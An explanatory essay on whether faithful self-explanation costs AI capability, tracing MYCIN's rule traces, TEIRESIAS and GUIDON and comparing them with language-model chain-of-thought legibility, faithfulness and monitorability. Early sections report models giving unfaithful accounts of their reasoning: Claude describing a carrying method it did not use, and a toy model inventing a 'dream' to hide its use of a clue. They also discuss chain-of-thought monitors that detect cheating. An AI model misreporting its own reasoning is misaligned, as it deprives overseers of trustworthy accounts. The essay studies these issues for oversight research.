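# Does Faithful Self-Explanation Limit What an AI System Can Do? The Expert-System Record and Modern Language Models

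## What is a faithful explanation, and how could requiring one reduce capability?

A faithful explanation of an AI system's answer reports the factors and steps that actually produced it. People want such explanations because they often cannot check the answer directly and would like to check how the system reached it instead. The rule-based expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s and the language models of the 2020s are very different technologies, but both have offered written accounts of how they reached their answers. In both cases, the worry is that a system required to show its reasoning will perform worse than one free to use whatever method works best. The size of any loss depends on what counts as showing the reasoning and on what the system is compared with.

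### Expert systems and language models

An expert system is a program that gives specialist advice by applying knowledge, usually if-then rules, supplied by human experts. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, divide such a program into a knowledge base, which holds the rules, and an inference engine, which applies them. Suppose a program has two rules about cars: if the headlights are dim, the battery is weak, and if the battery is weak, it needs charging. The engine can reason forward from dim headlights to the advice to charge the battery. It can also reason backward, as Buchanan and Shortliffe's medical system MYCIN mostly did. It would then start with the question of whether the battery needs charging, look for a rule that would settle it, and work back until it had to ask the user about the headlights. Buchanan (1981), in *Research on Expert Systems*,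 listed transparency, along with usefulness and performance, as a trait that set expert systems apart from other AI programs. The builders also had a practical motive for transparency. Experts and non-experts alike are more likely to accept a program that can explain its advice, according to Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977) in *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems*.

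A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour comes from billions of numerical settings learnt from text, rather than from rules written by people. The function takes in all the text so far, produces the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and then runs again on the lengthened text. A chain of thought is the text a model produces while working towards an answer. At first, users got one by asking for step-by-step working. Developers now train "reasoning models" to produce one every time, using reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest version of this training, in which the reward depends only on the final answer. Text that tends to lead to good answers becomes more common, and no one grades it for being readable or true. It is still mostly readable because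 the model first learnt from human writing.

### Legible, faithful and monitorable

These three words are easy to confuse, but an addition problem shows how they differ. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines what happens inside the company's model Claude when it adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Claude uses parallel paths, one estimating the total and another determining the last digit, which together give 95. Yet when a user asks Claude how it got 95, it describes the method taught in school, in which you carry the 1.

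That reply is legible, meaning that its intended reader can follow and check it. It also describes a correct way to add 36 and 59. But it is not faithful, because the model used a different method to reach 95.

Legibility depends on the reader, so a definition has to specify who the reader is. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, take the reader to be a human with the same language abilities as the person who asked the question. They count even a confused argument as legible if this reader can follow it. The reader can also be a model. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) judges a text partly by whether a weaker model can take over halfway and finish the problem. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish evidence on the legibility of their models' reasoning, but according to *Transparency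 Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), they define it differently.

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes the computation that produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that the judge takes for the program's real reasoning. If the explanation is unfaithful, its persuasiveness makes things worse. Researchers can measure plausibility by asking people, but faithfulness is much harder to establish because no one can yet read a language model's internal computation as a line of reasoning and compare the explanation with it. Researchers use indirect tests instead. *Enhancing Understanding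 of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

Monitorability is the most practical of the three. Reasoning is monitorable when an observer can use it to predict some property of the system's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating on a task. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explicitly defines this as depending on the monitor as well as the reasoning, since a more capable monitor learns more from the same text. Monitorability also depends on the property being predicted. Claude's account of its sum would help an observer predict the answer, but it would mislead one trying to predict what kinds of mistake the model is prone to, because it suggests errors in carrying, which are the wrong ones to look for.

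Unfaithful text can still be monitorable. The evaluation organisation METR gives a toy example in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). A model faces a problem too hard for it, along with a clue that the answer is 7 + 8 × 2. In its chain of thought, the model claims that the idea of multiplying 8 by 2 came from a dream, digresses, and then adds 7 to 16 to get 23. The dream is made up, so the text fails a strict test of faithfulness, but any reader can see that the model did not get 23 by solving the problem. Conversely, a printout of every number in a model's computation would be perfectly faithful, but almost no one could use it. For this reason, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, hold that evidence for either property does not by itself establish the other.

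### How an explanation relates to the computation

An expert system can explain an answer by showing the computation that produced it. The program records each rule the inference engine applies, in order, and shows the user that record in English, as a rule trace. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, call the early explanations fairly direct restatements of hand-coded rules. If the translation into English is sound, the explanation is faithful. If requiring a faithful explanation reduces capability, it does so earlier, when the builders commit to expressing a whole skill as rules.

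A chain of thought that a model relies on is part of its computation. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which have a fixed stack of layers. Within a single run, information passes up the stack and never back down. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) explain in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that a result near the top can re-enter at the bottom only as a written token, which the model takes in on its next run. A calculation with more successive steps than one run can hold therefore has to pass through the text, which serves as working memory. METR suggests thinking of the text more as a scratchpad for getting the task done than as an account of how it was done.

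This argument has two gaps. First, the model needs the tokens, but nothing in the design guarantees that they mean the same thing to the model as to a human reader. Second, much of the computation still happens between tokens, where the reader can't see it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use "opaque serial depth" for the length of the longest chain of operations a system can perform without passing through a readable step. The greater this depth, the more reasoning the system can do without writing it down.

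A separate process can also produce an explanation after the decision. This is called a reconstructive explanation, and Claude's account of its sum is an example. Jacovi and Goldberg describe another case, in which developers train an extra component on explanations written by people so that it can generate one for each decision. The component learns what explanations sound like, but nothing ties its output to the decision process. Some later builders of expert systems chose reconstruction because a rebuilt argument could be easier to understand than the trace.

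A chain of thought always comes before the final answer, but this order does not show whether the model used it to reach that answer. If the question is easy enough for the model to answer without writing, the text may rationalise a result that the model would have reached anyway. Emmons and colleagues therefore score only tasks that are hard enough to need the writing. An experiment is needed to tell whether a given chain of thought contributes to the answer.

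How an explanation relates to the system's computation affects whether requiring it reduces capability. A reconstructive explanation can leave capability untouched because it only adds text after the system has done its work, but there is no assurance that it is faithful. Getting that assurance usually requires constraining the computation itself, for example by making the system run on rules or making the model keep its scratchpad in plain language. Such a constraint rules out some ways of working, which may include the best ones.

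### Four forms of the capability tax

The capability tax is what one loses, against the best unconstrained system, by requiring legible or faithful reasoning. It comes in at least four forms, and the first two have simple formulas. For a given amount of computing C:

accuracy cost at C = (accuracy of the best unconstrained system using C) − (accuracy of the best legible system using C)

For a given level of accuracy A:

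compute cost at A = (computing the legible system needs to reach A) ÷ (computing the unconstrained system needs to reach A)

An accuracy cost of zero means that the requirement doesn't reduce accuracy, and a compute cost of one means that it doesn't increase compute. The formulas also work with "faithful" in place of "legible". The following example is invented and measures compute in arbitrary units per question.

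| Computing | Unconstrained system | Legible system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 80% |
| 2 | 88% | 85% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% |
| 8 | 91% | 89% |
| 16 | 91.5% | 90% |

With 4 units of compute, the unconstrained system scores 90% and the legible one 88%, a difference of two percentage points. The legible system needs 16 units to reach 90%, four times as much compute. Both figures correctly describe the same pair of systems, but the difference in accuracy makes the loss from legibility look smaller than the difference in compute does.

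The discrepancy comes from diminishing returns. Suppose the legible system trails by g points and gains s points each time its computing doubles. It then needs g/s doublings to catch up, or 2^(g/s) times as much computing as the other system. If it trails by two points and gains one point per doubling, it needs 2², or four, times as much. Extra computing helps more at the top of the table. The gap at 1 unit is four points, twice as large, but the legible system gains five points from its next doubling, so it needs only about 1.7 times as much computing to reach 84%. The gap in points and the compute multiple can therefore move in opposite directions, so neither can replace the other. If the legible system levelled off at 90%, the multiple for 91% would be infinite, because no amount of computing would get it there.

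A two-point drop in accuracy can understate the increase in errors. Falling from 90% to 88% correct means making twelve errors in a hundred instead of ten, an increase of one fifth.

Neither formula counts the gains a developer gives up by stopping training early, because both assume the systems are finished. Korbak and colleagues raise the possibility that a model's reasoning becomes harder to monitor as training continues, and that its developer then prefers an earlier checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training). Whatever capability the later training would have added is part of the loss. So is any capability that would have come from a design the developer decides not to pursue, such as latent reasoning, in which a model carries its intermediate computation in internal numbers instead of written words.

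Building a system also takes human effort, which accuracy scores don't measure. Buchanan reports an estimate by the AI researcher Donald Michie that the knowledge base of one of Michie's systems grew by about two rules a week, allowing for the time needed to find and correct errors. At that rate, a thousand rules would take nearly ten years.

### The choice of baseline

Each form of the tax is measured against a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the sign of the result. Suppose the table included one more invented system, the same language model with no chance to write anything before it answers, and that it scored 70% however many times it tried. Against this baseline, the legible system at 4 units is 18 points better, so the tax is negative. This comparison is fair for some purposes, since writing out steps does make language models more capable. But it does not isolate the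 effect of requiring legibility, because it attributes to readability all the gains that come from writing any text at all. Isolating that effect requires a baseline model that may write whatever helps, readable or not. A stricter critic will want a third comparison, with a model trained from the outset to reason without words. If no one has built a good one, the tax against it can only be forecast.

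OpenAI's use of the phrase "monitorability tax" shows how easily the baseline shifts, because the phrase covers two losses measured against different baselines. The proposal is to replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller model that reasons at length and is easier to monitor. The smaller model can match the capability of the large model as it originally ran, but it uses more computing. If the large model gets that extra computing too, the smaller one is slightly less capable.

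The same problem is clearer in expert systems. Switching off the explanation facility doesn't change the program's advice, because the program still applies the same rules to the same facts, so explanation appears not to reduce capability. But if the program is compared with a statistical method that never had to be expressed in rules, the loss of capability could be any size. Buchanan granted that statistical pattern-recognition programs performed well on many important problems, though he thought retracing their algebra gave little insight.

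The right baseline depends on the purpose. A hospital choosing between two finished programs should compare those two, regardless of what a third might have achieved. A developer deciding whether to give up readable reasoning in its next model has to make a comparison with a system that does not exist yet, so its estimate of how much capability is lost by keeping the reasoning readable can be no better than its guess about that system.

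## How did a rule-based expert system explain its own reasoning?

A group at Stanford built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections, including which organisms were probably responsible and which drugs to give. *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) collects the project's papers, which contain enough detail to follow one explanation from the stored rule to the words on the doctor's screen. The program typed a few dozen questions during a consultation, and the doctor could type WHY instead of answering any of them.

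### Rules, goals and the history tree

MYCIN stored each fact as an object, an attribute and a value, along with a number for the strength of belief in it. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* gives the example that the identity of ORGANISM-1 is Pseudomonas, with a strength of 0.8. ORGANISM-1 is the program's label for the first organism grown from the patient's current culture. A rule checks such facts and, if they hold, adds another. Rule 009, for instance, concludes with a strength of 0.8 that an organism is Neisseria if it is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round.

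Medical experts supplied the rules in English, and a programmer usually rewrote them in LISP, a programming language. In LISP, the first condition of Rule 009 is `(SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)`. CNTXT stands for the organism the program is considering, GRAM for the stain and GRAMNEG for the required result. SAME is a function that compares the recorded value with the required one. Scott, Clancey and colleagues report in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that every rule combined a few such building blocks, called primitives, from a library of 60. The rule base grew from 200 rules in 1975 to almost 500 in 1978, but describing the 60 primitives was enough to describe every rule, including any future rule built from the same primitives.

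A consultation began with a single "goal rule", whose first condition was that some organism needed treatment, and the program reasoned backward from there. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* describes two procedures that call each other. MONITOR checks a rule's conditions in order and calls FINDOUT when a condition depends on a missing fact. If the fact is a laboratory result, FINDOUT asks the doctor first and tries the rules only if the doctor doesn't know. If it is a matter of judgement, such as whether an organism is just a contaminant, FINDOUT tries the rules first and asks the doctor only if they fail. Those rules have conditions of their own, so each goal produces subgoals. The program therefore asked nearly every question in order to test a particular rule, and WHY displayed that rule.

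The program kept a record of this search, which Scott and colleagues call the history tree. Each entry is a goal, with a note of whether the program asked the doctor or tried rules. For each rule, the entry shows whether it succeeded and, if not, why it failed. Part of one published tree, slightly simplified, looks like this:

- Identity of ORGANISM-1: asked in question 7; Rule 009 failed; Rule 003 succeeded
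  - Gram stain: asked in question 11
  - Category: Rule 037 succeeded
    - Hospital-acquired or not: asked in question 15

### Asking WHY and HOW

Scott and colleagues print a consultation in which the program asks, as question 15, whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. Because the word could mean several things, the program first states how it has interpreted it, then replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It lists what it has already established: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). It adds that if the infection also began outside hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism is one of the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. The display ends with the number of the rule the program is applying, 037.

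The doctor types WHY again, and the program moves up one level in its reasoning. It needs the organism's category because Rule 003 uses the category to find the organism's identity. The blood culture came from a normally sterile source. If the organism also grows in air the way known members of its category do, Rule 003 gives evidence of 0.9 that each of those members is its identity.

HOW questions go in the other direction. When the doctor asks how the program established that the organism is facultative, the program cites Rule 027, which gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic (growing without oxygen). For the gram stain, it replies "You said so" and cites question 11. Every chain of HOW questions ends either at a rule with no further conditions to explain or at something the doctor typed.

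The WHY command moves up the history tree towards the top goal, and the HOW command moves down it. For either command, the program looks up a position in the tree and prints the rules around it, without any new reasoning about the patient.

### How certain was the conclusion?

The number in each rule is a certainty factor, which runs from −1 for a claim that is certainly false to +1 for one that is certainly true. Zero means either no evidence or evidence that balances out. The expert who contributed the rule chose its factor.

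Suppose the doctor answers that the infection began outside hospital, and that the doctor gave this answer, the stain and the shape without any reservation. Three of Rule 037's conditions then have a certainty of 1, and the fourth, that the organism is facultative, has 0.8. MYCIN treated a set of conditions as only as certain as the weakest of them, so the premise gets 0.8. The program multiplies this by the rule's own factor:

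0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

The system therefore records the conclusion that the organism is one of the Enterobacteriaceae with a strength of 0.64. The 0.8 that the doctor saw after typing WHY was correct, but it was the strength of the rule when its conditions are certain. A doctor who took it as the strength of the conclusion would be too confident.

When a second rule supports the same conclusion, MYCIN combines their positive factors X and Y as X + Y(1 − X). In another published consultation, Rule 085 adds 0.3 for the Enterobacteriaceae if the patient is immunosuppressed. If that rule applied here with full certainty, the total would be 0.64 + 0.3 × 0.36, or about 0.75. Each new piece of supporting evidence closes part of the remaining gap to 1, so the total never exceeds 1.

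Conflicting evidence is harder, and the Stanford group changed its method. *Explanation* (1980), a chapter on Randall Davis's extension of MYCIN's explanations, has a variant of the hospital consultation in which Rule 027 supports "facultative" at 0.8 and Rule 033 counts against it at 0.2. The program prints 0.6, which is simple subtraction. From about 1977, according to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the project used a different formula for factors of opposite sign:

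(X + Y) ÷ (1 − the smaller of |X| and |Y|)

With the same two rules, the newer formula gives 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75, so the printed 0.6 must come from the older one. If the result feeds into Rule 037, the Enterobacteriaceae get 0.48 under the older formula and 0.60 under the newer one.

William van Melle changed the formula because one contrary rule could cancel out any number of supporting ones. Eight or nine favourable rules might bring a claim to 0.999. A single opposing rule with a value of 0.8 would reduce that to 0.199, just under the threshold of 0.2 at which MYCIN treated a value as unknown. With the new formula, the result in the same case is more than 0.99.

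The rules' factors had two decimal places, but the recommended treatment depended little on that precision. In 1979 William Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every rule's factor to a coarser scale. With steps of 0.2, the list of suspected organisms changed in three cases and the recommended treatment in none. When they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list changed in nine cases and the treatment in three. One drug often covers several organisms, which probably explains much of this stability.

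The certainty factors could also mix likelihood with danger. The rules gave Pseudomonas extra weight in burned patients partly because it often kills and resists most common antibiotics, but the trace printed only the total. The group kept the scheme despite its theoretical flaws because MYCIN's decisions were good. Heckerman and Shortliffe later concluded in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* that belief networks, which rest on probability theory, overcome many of the scheme's limitations.

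### From LISP to English

The program produced its English by filling in blanks. Each function, attribute and list in the rule language had a short phrase, and a function's phrase had numbered blanks for the items it operated on. Shortliffe gives the example of a condition built on a function called GRID, whose phrase is "the (2) associated with (1) is known". Blank 2 is filled by "list of likely pathogens" and blank 1 by "the portal of entry of" plus the name of the object, here "the organism". The condition therefore reads "the list of likely pathogens associated with the portal of entry of the organism ...", where the portal of entry is the place the organism entered the body. The result could be stilted, but nobody had to write separate text for each rule. The program also used fixed thresholds to describe certainty, calling evidence "strongly suggestive" from 0.8 upwards, "suggestive"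 from 0.4 and "weakly suggestive" below that.

A different set of templates let the program search its own rules. The template for CONCLUDE, the function that records a new fact, has slots for the object, the attribute, the value, the certainty of the premise and the rule's own certainty factor, in that order. To find the rules that can identify Neisseria, the program takes those that conclude something about identity and keeps the ones with Neisseria in the value slot. When a user asks WHY, the templates also let the program separate the conditions it has already settled from those still open.

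MYCIN had two explanation components. The reasoning status checker handled the WHY and HOW commands during the consultation and explained the current line of reasoning. Because it accepted only a few fixed commands, it needed almost no language processing. The general question answerer accepted typed English, during or after the consultation, and answered questions about both the particular case and the medical knowledge in the rule base. It used a dictionary of about 1,400 words and some 50 sentence patterns to identify the type of question, then passed the question to a "specialist", a piece of code written for that type.

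The question answerer could explain why something had not happened, which WHY and HOW were not designed to do. In one example, the doctor asks why the program ruled out Streptococcus. The question answerer finds Rule 033, the only rule that could have reached that conclusion in this case, and reports that it requires a round organism. The program had already identified this one as a rod, so it never tried the rule. In another example, the question answerer explains that the program skipped Rule 112 to avoid circular reasoning, and offers to print the circle. But the question answerer had no memory of the conversation, so the doctor had to name the organism in every question about the case. It also couldn't compare two organisms, so a doctor who wanted to know whether they were the same had to ask for each identity separately.

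### From a debugging command to TEIRESIAS

MYCIN's explanation facility began as a convenience for programmers. Shortliffe had added a command called RULE, which displayed the LISP code of the rule that had prompted the current question. At the group's weekly meetings, people pointed out that the display would also help doctors if it were in English. A translation mechanism followed, and when the first journal article on MYCIN appeared in 1973, the program's only explanation was a translated rule. The project's history, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, says the group couldn't recall when it first thought of making the system transparent, and cautions against seeing explanation as having been a main aim from the start.

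By 1973, Gorry's group at MIT had built a program that advised on acute kidney failure using decision analysis, which weighs actions by their probabilities and values. The program made good decisions, but Gorry thought the method was too narrow to serve alone in a field as broad as kidney disease. In an essay that year, Gorry argued that if experts were to use and improve such a program directly, it "must be able to explain the reasons for its actions" in terms a physician could understand. Gorry wanted experts to be able to see each step and fact, and correct any that were wrong. The RULE command fell well short of this because it showed one rule and none of the reasoning above it.

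Davis joined the project at about this time and renamed the RULE command WHY. He also added the HOW command and a history tree, which let a doctor repeat WHY until reaching the top goal. This work became part of TEIRESIAS, his thesis program, which also helped experts correct MYCIN's rules. Carlisle Scott took on the question answerer as a master's project, and Clancey worked on it too.

*Explanation* shows how an expert could use the trace to find a rule that had been deliberately removed from MYCIN for the demonstration. In a consultation dated 24 November 1976, the program suggests *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas*, and the expert rejects *Pseudomonas*. The trace shows that the rule behind that suggestion applied only because the organism's category was unknown. The expert asks HOW and learns that two rules for determining the category had failed. One required a hospital-acquired infection,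 and the other was for meningitis in very young infants. Neither covered this adult, whose infection had started outside hospital, so the expert begins to type in a new rule, number 383. TEIRESIAS listed failed rules in this mode but left them out of ordinary consultations because most users didn't need them.

Davis also had to address overly long explanations. Some rules are little more than definitions, such as Rule 140, which assigns a gram-positive rod to the category of gram-positive rods. A specialist repeatedly typing WHY would have to read through such steps to reach the interesting ones. TEIRESIAS therefore gave each rule a distance of −log(CF), where CF is the rule's certainty factor, so a rule with a factor of 1 has zero distance and weaker rules have more. The program scaled the total distance between the current question and the top goal to 10, so a doctor could type WHY 4 to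 move about two-fifths of the way in one step.

In the chapter's example, WHY 4 covers three rules with factors of 0.9, 1.0 and 0.9. Their distances, in natural logarithms, are about 0.105, 0 and 0.105. The program compresses the three rules into one sentence, which links a question about how many organisms were present directly to the choice of organisms to treat. If that sentence skips too much, the doctor can type EXPLAIN to see the missing steps, or EXPLAIN 2 to see them in roughly half-sized pieces.

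The chapter describes the measure as crude. Certainty factors are not probabilities, so their logarithms have no formal meaning, and the measure ignores what the user already knows. It also treats any rule that is certain as trivial, which is often wrong. Rule 162 concludes, with a factor of 1.0, that treatment should cover an organism called Bacteroides if a patient with weakened defences has a blood infection that entered through the gut. A junior doctor might badly want to see this substantive medical rule, but the measure gives it a distance of zero. The measure was useful for shortening explanations but not for finding the steps most worth reading.

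### What the trace guaranteed, and what it left out

TEIRESIAS's designers put the accuracy of its explanations ahead of everything else, including how easy they were to understand. *Explanation* describes a temptation to "dress things up just a bit" and hide MYCIN's less impressive behaviour, which the designers resisted because a flattering account would have been useless for debugging.

Davis chose the application of a single rule as the smallest event to explain, and altered the inference engine to log every attempt to apply one. The explanation program then translated the same LISP code that the engine executed, so there was no separate description of the rule that could fall out of date. Rule 037, for example, changed over the years. In Shortliffe's earlier account, it requires an aerobic organism and doesn't mention hospitals. Once someone had edited the code, the explanation changed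 with it. A rule trace is therefore faithful by construction, at least about which rules the program applied and what they contained. The explanation still depended on hand-written phrases, which were often unclear, so TEIRESIAS sometimes added the numerical definition, such as a factor of at least 0.2 and below 1 for "known, but not with certainty".

The guarantee didn't extend to the rule interpreter, the code that decides which rules to try and when. The explanation system never read that code. Programmers built their own understanding of it into the specialists and the WHY and HOW routines. According to *Explanation*, almost any change to MYCIN's control structure meant rewriting the explanation routines to match. Here the explanation was a second description of the code, and it stayed accurate only as long as someone maintained it. The same was true of answers about what the program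 would do later, such as how it would identify an organism, because separate software produced them by simulating the interpreter.

Some of MYCIN's behaviour also fell outside its rules. The first eight or nine questions came from a start-up routine, so a doctor who typed WHY there could uncover puzzling operations. TEIRESIAS needed special replies for MYCIN's standard questions. Rule writers sometimes ordered a rule's conditions so that the program would investigate one thing before another, but the system did not record which rules they had arranged this way, so a trace of such a rule would show the order without the reason for it.

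Drug selection was the most serious omission from MYCIN's explanations. MYCIN had to cover all the likely organisms with as few drugs and side effects as possible, and much of that calculation was in complex LISP code that TEIRESIAS couldn't explain. A doctor could trace the diagnosis step by step but not the choice of drugs, which was the part the doctor would act on. Clancey worked on moving the procedure into rules so that the explanation routines could explain it. The dose calculation was too mathematical for rules, so Scott and the pharmacist Sharon Bennett adapted its code to produce its own explanations.

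*Explanation* argues more broadly that no one could yet add explanation to a finished program, because the requirement to explain "strongly constrains the methodology chosen" and the control structure. MYCIN could explain itself because its diagnostic reasoning consisted of steps that a doctor might recognise. A diagnostic program based on Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, has no such steps. Buchanan saw the same difficulty in statistical pattern-recognition programs.

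## What did an accurate rule trace fail to explain?

The MYCIN group expected its program to teach medicine as well as give advice. In 1974 Shortliffe predicted that medical students would make up a large share of MYCIN's regular users because they could learn so much by questioning it. According to *Intelligent Computer-Aided Instruction*, a chapter in the project's collected papers, the group believed that the rules already contained the medical knowledge a student needed and that only teaching skill was missing. William Clancey, who had joined the project in January 1975, tried to add that skill with a tutoring program called GUIDON. His attempt led to the most detailed criticism anyone made of MYCIN's explanations.

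### A tutor built on MYCIN's rules

*Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring* (Clancey, 1979) describes a session with GUIDON, a tutoring program. The student plays the consultant, and GUIDON gives the patient's age, sex, race and laboratory reports. The student then asks for more facts and proposes causes of the infection, and GUIDON compares these questions and proposals with what MYCIN asked and concluded in the same case. GUIDON teaches from MYCIN's medical rules, of which there are about 450, and uses about 200 rules of its own to run the conversation, such as rules for when to interrupt.

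*From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* (Clancey, 1986) identifies one trial as a turning point. The student suggests that the bacterium Neisseria is causing the infection and gives the patient's age, 34, as the reason. GUIDON replies that the age is not evidence for Neisseria, yet one of MYCIN's rules links Neisseria to patients between 15 and 55. MYCIN had not applied that rule because it had not yet settled the rule's other conditions. GUIDON therefore found no conclusion about Neisseria and would have rejected any reason the student offered.

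GUIDON could not identify age as the condition that pointed to Neisseria, because a MYCIN rule listed its conditions without recording the purpose of each. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, an early version of the full analysis, Clancey (1982) calls it "completely surprising" how little the explanation facility could do for a student.

One problem was that the WHY command only displayed the rule behind a question. A student who types it may instead want to know why the rule is true, or why the program is asking this question now rather than another. Davis had already pointed out that MYCIN lacked the knowledge to answer either question. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, identifies the missing knowledge by analyzing individual rules.

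### The tetracycline rule

One of MYCIN's rules is not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight (seven in some of Clancey's papers). Clancey wrote an essay about this rule in April 1975, after finding that someone could understand every word of it and still have no idea why it was correct.

Tetracycline binds to growing bones and teeth by chelation, which permanently discolours the teeth. People do not want blackened teeth, and doctors avoid drugs that cause undesirable changes in the body. MYCIN contained none of this reasoning. A trace that displayed the tetracycline rule would have been perfectly faithful, but it would have left its reader as puzzled as Clancey was.

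Knowing the reason for the rule helps a doctor decide when to break it. If the infection could kill the child and no other drug is available, a doctor who knows that tetracycline only harms the teeth can decide to use it anyway. A doctor who has seen only the rule can't tell whether breaking it would affect the child's appearance or endanger the child's life.

*Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* (Wallis and Shortliffe, 1982) gives another example of the same gap. A user asks whether MYCIN treats Pseudomonas blood infections with the drug carbenicillin. MYCIN lists three pairs of drugs as first choices, each including carbenicillin, and three single drugs as second choices. It doesn't mention that the paired drugs strengthen each other's effect, which is the reason for using two.

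Some rules need little justification. They identify an organism by its properties, follow from medical definitions, or state ordinary facts, such as that a male patient is not pregnant. For these, Clancey thought it enough to tell the student what sort of rule it was. Rules that rest on a causal process are harder to justify because the explanation has no natural end. Explaining chelation, for example, soon leads to the theory of chemical bonds. In practice, people stop asking when they reach something familiar, such as the fact that black teeth are undesirable. How much to explain therefore depends on the reader, and MYCIN had no information about its readers.

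### The alcoholic rule

Rule 535 concerns meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. MYCIN checks the rule's five conditions in order. If all of them hold, the rule gives evidence of 0.3 for the bacterium Diplococcus and 0.2 for *E. coli*. The conditions serve quite different purposes, although they look alike on the screen.

| Condition | Its job |
|---|---|
| The infection is meningitis | Sets the context |
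| Only circumstantial evidence is available | Separates this rule from a near-twin for cases with laboratory evidence |
| The meningitis is bacterial | Narrows the context |
| The patient is over 17 | Prevents a needless question |
| The patient is an alcoholic | Provides the medical evidence |

The age condition in Rule 535 only stops MYCIN from asking whether a small child drinks alcohol. Knowing that a patient is 34 gives no reason to suspect Diplococcus. In the rule that GUIDON got wrong, however, age was the evidence for Neisseria. MYCIN's rule language wrote both conditions the same way, so neither GUIDON nor a student reading the trace could tell a screening condition from a medical finding. A careful reader of Rule 535 might well conclude that being an adult is a risk factor for Diplococcus.

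The assumption behind the age condition is also only roughly true, since some teenagers are alcoholics. Clancey suggests giving such an assumption its own certainty factor, which was impossible while only the order of the conditions expressed the assumption.

A larger omission was the general principle that circumstantial evidence still counts, but for less, once there is physical evidence. For example, a rule nearly identical to Rule 535 lets MYCIN count alcoholism as evidence even when the laboratory has found organisms, but gives it less weight. Clancey and Letsinger (1981), in *NEOMYCIN*, found 40 pairs of rules that followed this principle, but none of the rules stated it. A student could have read faithful English translations of all 80 rules without learning it.

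Alcoholism points to Diplococcus because the organism normally lives in the mouth and throat, and alcoholics may inhale their own secretions, which carries it into the lungs. From there the blood can take it to the membranes around the brain. Alcoholism also weakens the body's defences. Clancey wrote a small program that gave explanations of this kind for MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules on bacterial meningitis. It matched each rule to a step in a standard sequence of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. Clancey first had to tell the program which of the rules' conditions were only screens or context, so that it could set them aside.

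### The steroids rule

Rule 543 has the same three context conditions and one piece of evidence, that the patient is taking corticosteroids. It gives 0.4 for *E. coli*, 0.2 for Klebsiella and 0.1 for Pseudomonas. Clancey uses it to distinguish three kinds of knowledge that a good explanation draws on but MYCIN did not represent.

- **Support** is the justification for the rule. Steroids impair the immune response, which leaves the patient open to infection by bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body.
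- **Structure** is the set of categories that connects the rule to others. Taking steroids is one cause of a suppressed immune system, which is one way of being a "compromised host", a patient with weakened defences. The three organisms are all gram-negative rods, which are unusual causes of meningitis.
- **Strategy** is the plan that makes the rule worth trying at a given moment. Here the plan is to look for anything about the patient that would widen the list of suspects beyond the common ones.

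MYCIN had so little structural knowledge that it had no record that *E. coli* is a bacterium, but some fragments of strategy were implicit in its rules. In one consultation, MYCIN asks whether the patient is a compromised host, and the doctor types WHY three times. The first reply shows a rule that a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed. The second shows a rule that a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received steroids. Only the third shows the steroids rule. All three replies are accurate, but none explains that MYCIN is asking a broad question because the answer may make narrower ones unnecessary. The doctor has to work out this sensible strategy alone, though a teacher could explain it in a sentence.

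A deeper explanation often contains less detail. MYCIN's rule on protein in the spinal fluid was a table with five ranges and a set of certainty factors for each, and a trace could only print that table. The expert's summary was that low protein suggests a short, acute illness and high protein a severe or long-lasting one. That summary rested on a still simpler idea, that infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord stimulates the production of protein. Clancey argues that, for someone trying to understand the rule, the general idea comes before the molecular details.

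### When the true answer is useless

The order of MYCIN's questions depended partly on the order of conditions within a rule, which rule writers sometimes chose deliberately without recording why. For instance, the meningitis rules put "the infection is meningitis" before "the meningitis is bacterial", so that the program worked from general categories to specific ones. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) points out that MYCIN could not explain this order, although it portrayed its steps accurately.

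The other source was the order of the rules. When several rules could help settle a goal, MYCIN tried them in numerical order, which reflected when people had entered them. In one published consultation, for example, MYCIN asks in turn about neurosurgery, crowded living conditions, alcoholism, infection in hospital, inflammation of the epiglottis, ear infection, removal of the spleen, and burns. The questions about alcoholism and the spleen both bear on Diplococcus, but three questions about other matters separate them.

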